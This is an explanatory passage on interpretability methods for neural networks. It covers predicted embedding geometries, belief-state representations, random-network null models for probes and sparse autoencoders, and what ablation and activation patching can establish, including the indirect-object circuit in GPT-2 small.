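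Even a good match tests only the points whose positions the theory predicts. For weekdays, the theory predicts seven points on a ring, but not whether the positions between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues reported that times early in the day shift a weekday towards the day before and late times shift it towards the day after, as though the ring were continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as far as clock times did.

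They then changed the activation for a weekday in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large change along a direction outside the ring, which separated early from late times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The weekdays therefore seem to be seven separate states arranged in a circle, and the theory doesn't predict a smooth curve through them. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Feucht and others showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it.

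### Other symmetries and the night sky

Shifting the calendar by a month is only one kind of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any finite group, such as the card rearrangements that small networks learned to combine, and to continuous groups such as rotations of a sphere. If the operations in a group leave the co-occurrence scores unchanged, the coordinates of the word vectors come from the group's matrix representations. For the months, these reduce to sines and cosines.

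Researchers can measure how closely the text has the symmetry. Storan and colleagues replaced the score for each pair of months with the average for all pairs equally far apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in a small Wikipedia collection. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, they tested a symmetry that includes shifting every chord by the same interval and swapping major with minor by inversion. It accounted for 82% of the variation with 19 adjustable numbers instead of 300, and none of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The arrangement derived from the symmetry matched the chord embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. This arrangement contains the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to order the keys.

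Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that large language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, roughly where they appear in the sky. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the coordinates should be *spherical harmonics*, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three simplest give an object's position on the sphere. The theory also predicts something the original finding did not include, weaker groups of five and seven coordinates that vary more quickly across the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the published activations and found harmonics in the predicted order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine similarity was 0.92 for the simplest group and 0.73 for the next, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 after shuffling the objects.

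This result confirms a new prediction about the shape, but it doesn't show that the shape came from text. Nobody could count the words in Mistral's training data, so the researchers checked the symmetry in the activations. Harmonics follow almost automatically if the similarity between activations depends only on angle.

The evidence linking the geometry to text comes from four astronomy books with 131,000 tokens in total. Their word statistics also produced a sphere, with an average similarity of 0.55, while 95% of shuffled versions scored below 0.32. For the next group of harmonics, the similarity was 0.39, just above the shuffled versions' 95th percentile of 0.35. Storan and colleagues chose these books from 24 because their statistics correlated with positions in the sky, so part of the match comes from the selection. They show by simulation that such a small collection would give a match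 about this weak even if the theory were exactly right. A better test would fix the choice of books in advance and use far more text.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

The other route to a predicted geometry starts from the process that generates the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state. The best they can do is keep a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state, and revise it after every token:

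new belief = (old belief × T) / (sum of its entries)

T is a matrix for the token just seen. Each entry gives the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting that token.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. With no information, the belief about which state the process is in is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Seeing an A changes it to (0.85, 0.08, 0.08). A second A changes it to (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a B after the first A gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Every token maps the triangle into part of itself, and repeating this produces a fractal, with similar patterns at smaller and smaller scales.

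Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next token in such sequences. They then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training and was still there when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. Fitting the map is a demanding test because one linear map has to put all 59,049 possible ten-token sequences in roughly the right place.

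A second process emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Different beliefs often imply the same next-token probabilities, so a network that tracked only those probabilities could merge them. The transformer kept them apart, and distances between the fitted points agreed closely with distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer held the whole pattern, so the researchers joined the activations from all four layers. But the process has only 36 belief states, and a linear map from 256 dimensions can send 36 well-separated points to almost any arrangement. This result is therefore good evidence that the network distinguishes the beliefs, but weaker evidence for their geometry than the fractal is.

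According to the theory, a system that predicts as well as possible must keep enough information to distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures. The theorem that Shai and colleagues rely on covers recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward from token to token, and they treat its conclusion as a hypothesis for transformers. The theory also doesn't imply that a linear map can recover the beliefs. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The evidence that trained transformers do represent them linearly is empirical. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention limits how a transformer can update its beliefs, which modifies the ideal pattern.

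### Belief states in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on six open language models not trained on these processes. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, chosen partly because language models can learn to predict them. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

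The high scores alone are weak evidence. In three of the four families, probes recovered the full process's beliefs surprisingly well even when the letters came from simpler processes, in which each letter depended on at most the one before. Stronger evidence is that the full process usually gave a higher score, and that the size of the gap tracked the theory's predictions. Intervening to replace one belief with another also moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. But a belief includes the next-letter probabilities, and Balcells and colleagues could not show that the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

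All these tests require knowing the hidden process that generated the data, and nobody knows the one behind natural text. The theory still applies in principle, because a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can generate any text, but nobody can calculate the pattern it predicts to compare with the activations. Shai and colleagues also expect realistic processes to have more states than a model has dimensions, so the model would have to compress the pattern in some unknown way. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for groups of directions that might encode beliefs. Only one group passed tests of both prediction and intervention, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

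Another option is to hide a known process in ordinary-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed at random, but only to a neighbour. A small transformer trained from scratch on this text tracked the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score did not depend on learning the ring.

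Jerpelea then asked whether the eight states themselves lay in a ring. Their average activations did, but this could have been an artefact. Just after a change, the activations may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so averaging could pull neighbours together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions. A direct search for a circle still found one that explained 38% of the variance, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the true order did no better than a typical one. The same check would suit any ring found by averaging activations over running text, where neighbouring values of a concept tend to follow one another.

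## How to compare a finding with random baselines

Jerpelea's ring of hidden states was convincing partly because the control models, which had no ring to learn, did not show one. When no derivation predicts a structure, the first test to ask for is whether the method would report the same structure in a network that had not learned it. If it would, the structure may come from the method, the architecture or the data, and repeating the measurement on more examples won't help.

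### Saliency maps and edge detectors

The test became well known through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

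Two of the methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained network. Such maps look sensible because people expect a network recognising a bird to attend to the bird's outline.

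The result for some other methods depended on how the maps were compared. With integrated gradients, the bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights. But when Adebayo and colleagues considered whether each pixel counted for or against the decision, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

### What each null model tests

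A null model removes one thing and keeps the rest, so it can only test claims about the thing it removes.

| Null model | What it keeps | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, all weights random | Architecture and input text | Training created the structure |
| Same network, random weights except the embeddings | Also the trained word vectors | The later layers add to what the word vectors already contain |
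| Random directions of the same length | The trained network | This direction matters more than an arbitrary one |
| Labels shuffled before fitting a probe | The activations and the number of examples per label | The probe relies on a real link between activations and labels |
| Labels shuffled before training the network | Architecture and inputs | The structure depends on what the network learned about the labels |
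| Random vectors with the same mean and spread as the activations | The overall shape of the data | The activations have finer structure, such as clusters or sparse features |

A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a direction for "French text" might have a much larger effect than random directions but also be present in a network with random layers, because French words have their own embeddings.

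### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models, which are open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three random versions. The first had the weights from just before training. The second had fresh random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they fed noise to the trained model by giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

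They then scored a sample of the autoencoders' *units* (dictionary entries). A language model described each unit from the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge which highlighted words really activated the unit. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

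In a random network, every occurrence of "Paris" still starts from the same vector, so the later activations at "Paris" tend to resemble one another. An autoencoder can learn a unit that responds to them, and "the word Paris" accurately describes that unit. The noise control has no such regularity. Consistent with this explanation, Heap and colleagues found that units in the random versions tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas units in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

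Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks have activations that autoencoders can describe. The input may already contain sparse features in superposition, which random layers preserve. If a vector is Dz, where z lists the few active features and D holds their directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same features in new directions. Random layers may also make data sparser. In small experiments, a random two-layer network made data easier to rewrite as a few active units, even when the data were pure noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

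On either explanation, the autoencoder may describe the random network correctly, so a high average score is not enough to infer learned computation. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained models, and they cite a chess study in which autoencoders extracted much more from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the input the way an unusual word is.

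### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead, to test whether the autoencoder's learned parts do better than arbitrary ones. They already had reason for doubt, because most of the autoencoders they tested on artificial data reconstructed it fairly well but missed nearly all the true features.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which units are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each active unit contributes. In one handicapped version, the decoder kept its random starting directions. In another, the encoder kept its random starting weights and learned only the thresholds at which units become active. In the *soft-frozen* version, the decoder's directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the results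 for BatchTopK, a common type of autoencoder, with 73,728 units on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how well the best single unit identifies a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment. The editing score is the average of success at changing one fact, such as moving Paris to Japan, and success at leaving other facts unchanged, such as the language Parisians speak.

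Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results as 0.87 for the random baselines against 0.90 for trained autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieved all three baseline scores. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing.

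All three scales also effectively start at about 0.5. Guessing scores that much on interpretability and probing, and an edit that changes nothing scores that much on editing because it leaves all the other facts intact. On Llama 3 8B, one random version explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained autoencoder. We can therefore learn very little from editing scores on that model. In the table, the frozen decoder keeps most of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing when probing, but only about a quarter of its advantage over doing nothing when editing.

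One objection is that the soft-frozen version still learns. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can turn far enough to reach 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to score well. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a turn of up to 18 degrees, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach a similarity of 0.31 with it.

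Both versions that restricted the decoder still let the encoder train freely. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a unit is active, which the encoder determines, so the version with a frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for these scores. It scored 0.64 on probing, and only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Even the 0.64 may partly reflect the number of units, because among tens of thousands of random units, some will match a topic by chance.

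Across both language models, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better in only 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the other 19 comparisons don't show that the versions are equally good.

In the artificial data, TopK recovered far more of the true features than the other types did. On Gemma, its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simplified data. This doesn't follow, because the Gemma scores can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, and so can't show whether TopK found the true features there. TopK also outperformed the other types on a second artificial benchmark, in which features were correlated.

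### A derived geometry that also appears in controls

Findings derived from theory need random baselines too. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives how a model should represent nested categories, such as animals and mammals. A language model takes the dot product of its final activation with each token's output vector, and a larger dot product makes that token more likely. The paper defines the vector for "animal" as one that, when added to the activation, makes animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to each other.

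Adding a vector v changes the log-odds between two tokens by the dot product of v with the difference between their output vectors. So if adding the vector for "animal" leaves the odds between birds and mammals unchanged, that vector must be perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. Similarly, the vector for "mammal" must equal the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it. Like the result about the shape of syntax trees, this one is conditional. It assumes that exact concept vectors exist, and Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce perfect ones.

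They tested the prediction in Gemma 2B on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They first rescaled the output vectors to vary equally in all directions (*whitening*), then estimated a vector for each category from its words. As predicted, the angle between a parent category's vector and the vector added to it to get a child category's vector was close to 90 degrees.

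*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on emotions, on invented categories of unrelated words, and on random, untrained output vectors. The right angles appeared each time. Even joy and sadness were perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

A version of their example shows why. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length one. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". Under Park and colleagues' definition, each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors:

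blegg = (a + b + c)/3

lant = a

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The right angle arises only because every lant is a blegg. Golechha and colleagues add the vectors, which would give 1 − 3 = −2, when they should average them, but their point still holds with averages. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which is also why random branching gives approximate syntax trees. The finding that categories form the corners of solid shapes is even weaker, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

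In one control, Park and colleagues gave each category a random parent, and the cosine moved far from zero. This is less informative than it looks, because the child vector minus the parent vector has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent even when child and parent are unrelated and equal in length. In another control, they shuffled which vector belonged to which word, and the right angles remained, as the blegg example would suggest.

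They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. The incomplete overlap explains a drop of this size. If the word vectors were perpendicular and each category were estimated as a simple average, the cosine would be −0.24 for a parent with twice as many words as the child and −0.19 for one with three times as many.

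The real vectors avoid this drop because the words left out of a sample resemble the words in it. This is good evidence that the model groups words by category, but weaker evidence for the predicted right angles. With simple averages, the differences between a parent and the subcategories that make it up cancel out, so the cosines would scatter around zero anyway.

Nava and Wyart (2026) make a sharper prediction in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They start by observing that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur together more often. For regular trees in which every category has two subcategories, they prove that the main directions of variation separate broad branches before narrow ones. In a small tree of seven words about organisms, their fitted formula gives an eigenvalue of 2.7 for the direction that separates animals from plants,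 and 1.8 for each of the directions that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

If the words had unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, all these eigenvalues would be equal, so such vectors would not produce the predicted pattern, though they would still produce the right angles. Nava and Wyart found the pattern in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from a special mechanism for hierarchy or from exactly perpendicular concept vectors.

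### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against stated alternatives.

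The simplest alternative is that a random network would give an equally good result. To test this, one computes the same score for the trained network and for B networks from the null model:

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 20 versions of BERT with random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. They also tested probes for the locations of places on a small Pythia model, using baselines that randomised everything except the embeddings. The embeddings alone held some geographical information, but by the last layers, probes on the trained model were clearly better than probes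 on the randomised ones.

With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and p rises to 0.095 if one of them matches the trained network. The result for film reviews may therefore mean only that one of the 20 random networks did as well as the trained one. A standard correction for testing 12 layers, which divides the 5% threshold by 12, would require at least 239 random networks.

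Méloux and colleagues call beating random networks "a very low bar" and want explanations to be compared with serious alternatives. In their framework, researchers first specify which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. For a circuit, the questions might be what the network outputs when various components are removed, and the candidates might be all circuits below a certain size. If two very different circuits answer the questions equally well, the task does not *identify* the explanation. More data of the same kind won't distinguish the circuits, so the researchers should report both or ask questions that the two circuits answer differently.

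Zhong and colleagues' work on modular addition is a good example of such a test, though it predates the proposal. They compared two explicit formulas, the clock and the pizza, on the same network, and one fitted the network's outputs clearly better. For most findings in language models, nobody has written down a rival explanation, and the framework doesn't supply one.

### Choosing a null model

1. **Name what the claim credits.** If the claim is that training produced the structure, randomise the weights. If it is that a particular direction is special, keep the network and randomise the direction.
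2. **Keep everything else as similar as possible.** Heap and colleagues' random networks resembled the trained ones more closely when their weights had the same scale. For categories, keep their sizes and the overlaps between them. A careless baseline can make a weak finding look strong.
3. **Repeat the whole method, including the search.** If the researchers picked the best of 73,728 units, they should also pick the best of 73,728 random ones.
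4. **Find out what doing nothing scores.** Scores of 0.55 and 0.72 look fairly close until one knows that the scale starts at about 0.5.
5. **Choose the measure in advance and run enough random copies.** The number should allow for every layer, direction and concept that the researchers tested.
6. **Give up only the claim that failed.** If random networks show the structure too, training did not create it, but it may still be readable and useful for detection. If they don't, training probably did create it, and whether the network uses it is a question for interventions.

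## What interventions can establish without a theory

Random baselines can't show whether the network uses a structure, so researchers test that with interventions. Interventions don't require a theory of why the structure exists, and a well-designed one can support specific claims. But an intervention can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally works.

### Ablation, patching and steering

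*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but later layers may behave oddly if zero is a value the component never produces. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs removes only what varies between those inputs.

*Activation patching* inserts an activation from one input while the network processes another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher stores one component's activation from the first sentence and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers can patch a whole component or only the part of its activation that lies along a chosen direction.

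*Steering* adds the same vector to the activation whatever the input, and measures how the model's behaviour shifts.

### Which claims need which evidence

Joshi and colleagues classify interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. The lowest level is association, such as a correlation between an activation and an answer. The second level is the average effect of an intervention over a set of inputs. The highest level is the counterfactual, or what would have happened on the same input if one thing had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

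If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a chat model will refuse a harmful request, this shows only that the activations and refusals are associated, because something in an earlier layer might cause both. If changing the activations makes refusals more frequent, the layer affects refusal on average. To explain why the model answered one particular harmful request, a researcher has to know what it would have done with that request if the activations had been different.

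| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Refusal is readable from this layer" | Association |
| "This description predicts when the autoencoder unit is active" | Association |
| "Removing this head lowers accuracy on these prompts" | Average effect |
| "Adding this vector makes refusals more frequent" | Average effect |
| "This request got through because the refusal signal was weak" | Counterfactual, for that request |
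| "The model needed this circuit to give this answer" | Counterfactual, for that input |
| "This is *the* circuit for the task" | Counterfactual, and tests that rule out other circuits |

Joshi and colleagues, who consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, are too pessimistic about some of them. Unlike a doctor, who can't both treat and not treat the same patient, a researcher can run a network twice on the same input and change one activation the second time. This directly tests whether zeroing a certain head would have changed a certain answer. Claims are harder to test when nobody knows which change to make. For example, it is unclear what a model's activations would have been if it had not registered a request as harmful.

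### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes the best-studied circuit in a language model. The paper examines how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One can find it by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains.

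The proposed circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, which work roughly as follows. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* detect that the name occurred before and pass on its earlier position. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the *name-mover heads* attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. *Previous-token heads* and *induction heads* provide another way to detect the repetition. *Negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to, and *backup name movers* take over if the ordinary ones fail.

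To measure performance, Wang and colleagues subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. This *logit difference* averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. They then ablated all attention heads outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, a measure researchers call *faithfulness*. They left all the MLPs in place, so this result applies to the circuit and the MLPs together.

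A circuit can be highly faithful and still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their function.

"Interpretability in the Wild" added a stricter test than whether the circuit's score matches the full model's. If the circuit includes everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, so it was at least as faithful as the 26-head circuit, but it did clearly worse on the stricter test with random sets and whole classes.

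The circuit also led to the prediction that, if the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. The result is good evidence that repetition matters, but weaker evidence for the role of the particular heads. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

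### How the score depends on the ablation

The figure of 87% also depends on details of the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, what to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every word. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

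They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Scores were lower when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every word. Scores were much higher, with a median well over 100%, when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. This version best matches the original hypothesis, which specified connections between heads at particular words. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so the ablation has removed something that normally lowers the score.

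A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The circuit scores 100% if one averages the logit differences first, but 137.5% if one calculates a percentage for each prompt and then averages. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands. Their circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so a good average effect doesn't support claims about particular inputs.

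Miller and colleagues argue that no single method of ablation is the right one. Their example is a tiny transformer that they did not have to reverse-engineer, because its weights came from a known program. One connection in it carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information and breaks the program, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't belong. Both results are correct, because the two methods test different things. For GPT-2, zeroing tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Averaging over similar sentences leaves that part intact and tests only how the model chooses between names.

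### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Researchers often look for a single direction that carries a piece of information, such as which name came first. One popular method, *distributed alignment search*, uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. Makelov and colleagues show that the network may not use the direction this method finds.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but is multiplied by zero, and the second would change the output if it weren't always zero.

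Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Patching the third unit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5 (2 × 2 + 1). In this second patch, variation in the first unit activates the second, which never happens when the network runs normally.

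Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched for directions that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places, first in an MLP that seemed to contribute little to the task, and then in the *residual stream*, the running total that all layers add to. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model prefers the other name.

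| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later steps don't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the full MLP activation had a slight opposite effect. An MLP with random weights still contained a direction with an even stronger effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. The direction there also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

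Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction may contain an ignored part. When they remove the ignored part of the third unit's direction in the three-unit network, only 20% of the effect remains. The test would therefore rule out the one unit that carries the input to the output.

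This counterexample depends on whether the direction is rescaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and patching along a direction normally requires restoring its length to one. Patching along the rescaled direction gives an output of 5, which removes Wu and colleagues' objection, although they expect rescaling to strengthen it. But patching along the misleading direction also gives 5. This network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, so the test can't distinguish between any two directions. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 combinations of its 3,072 hidden values, so the test can be informative there.

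Wu and colleagues also object to the size of the effect. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream, and they regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one of them may matter even if it doesn't change the answer alone. Both groups agree that the MLP patch changes the output. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but it doesn't show where the model keeps the information. Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole activation takes little work and helps show where that is.

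### Several circuits that pass the same tests

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

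They also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms, yet 159 ways of matching them to the neurons passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm.

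Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. XOR is also an unusually weak test, because it has only four combinations of inputs. Language tasks offer far more inputs on which rival explanations could differ, but nobody can list all the possible explanations for a large model. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

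Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same organism at the level of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose. This is a good reason not to worry when two accounts of a network differ in detail, but it doesn't help with the XOR networks, where the explanations contradict each other even though they are at the same level and serve the same purpose.

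### Maps that can fit any algorithm

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which means choosing directions in activation space. But some information may not lie along directions, so researchers may be tempted to use more flexible maps.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without any restriction on the map between network and algorithm, every network implements every algorithm for its task. This means there is always a reversible map for which patching the network has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, each layer can still lead to any output, and the algorithm's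 steps fit the order of the layers. Under these assumptions, if any map is allowed, successful patching shows nothing about which algorithm the network uses.

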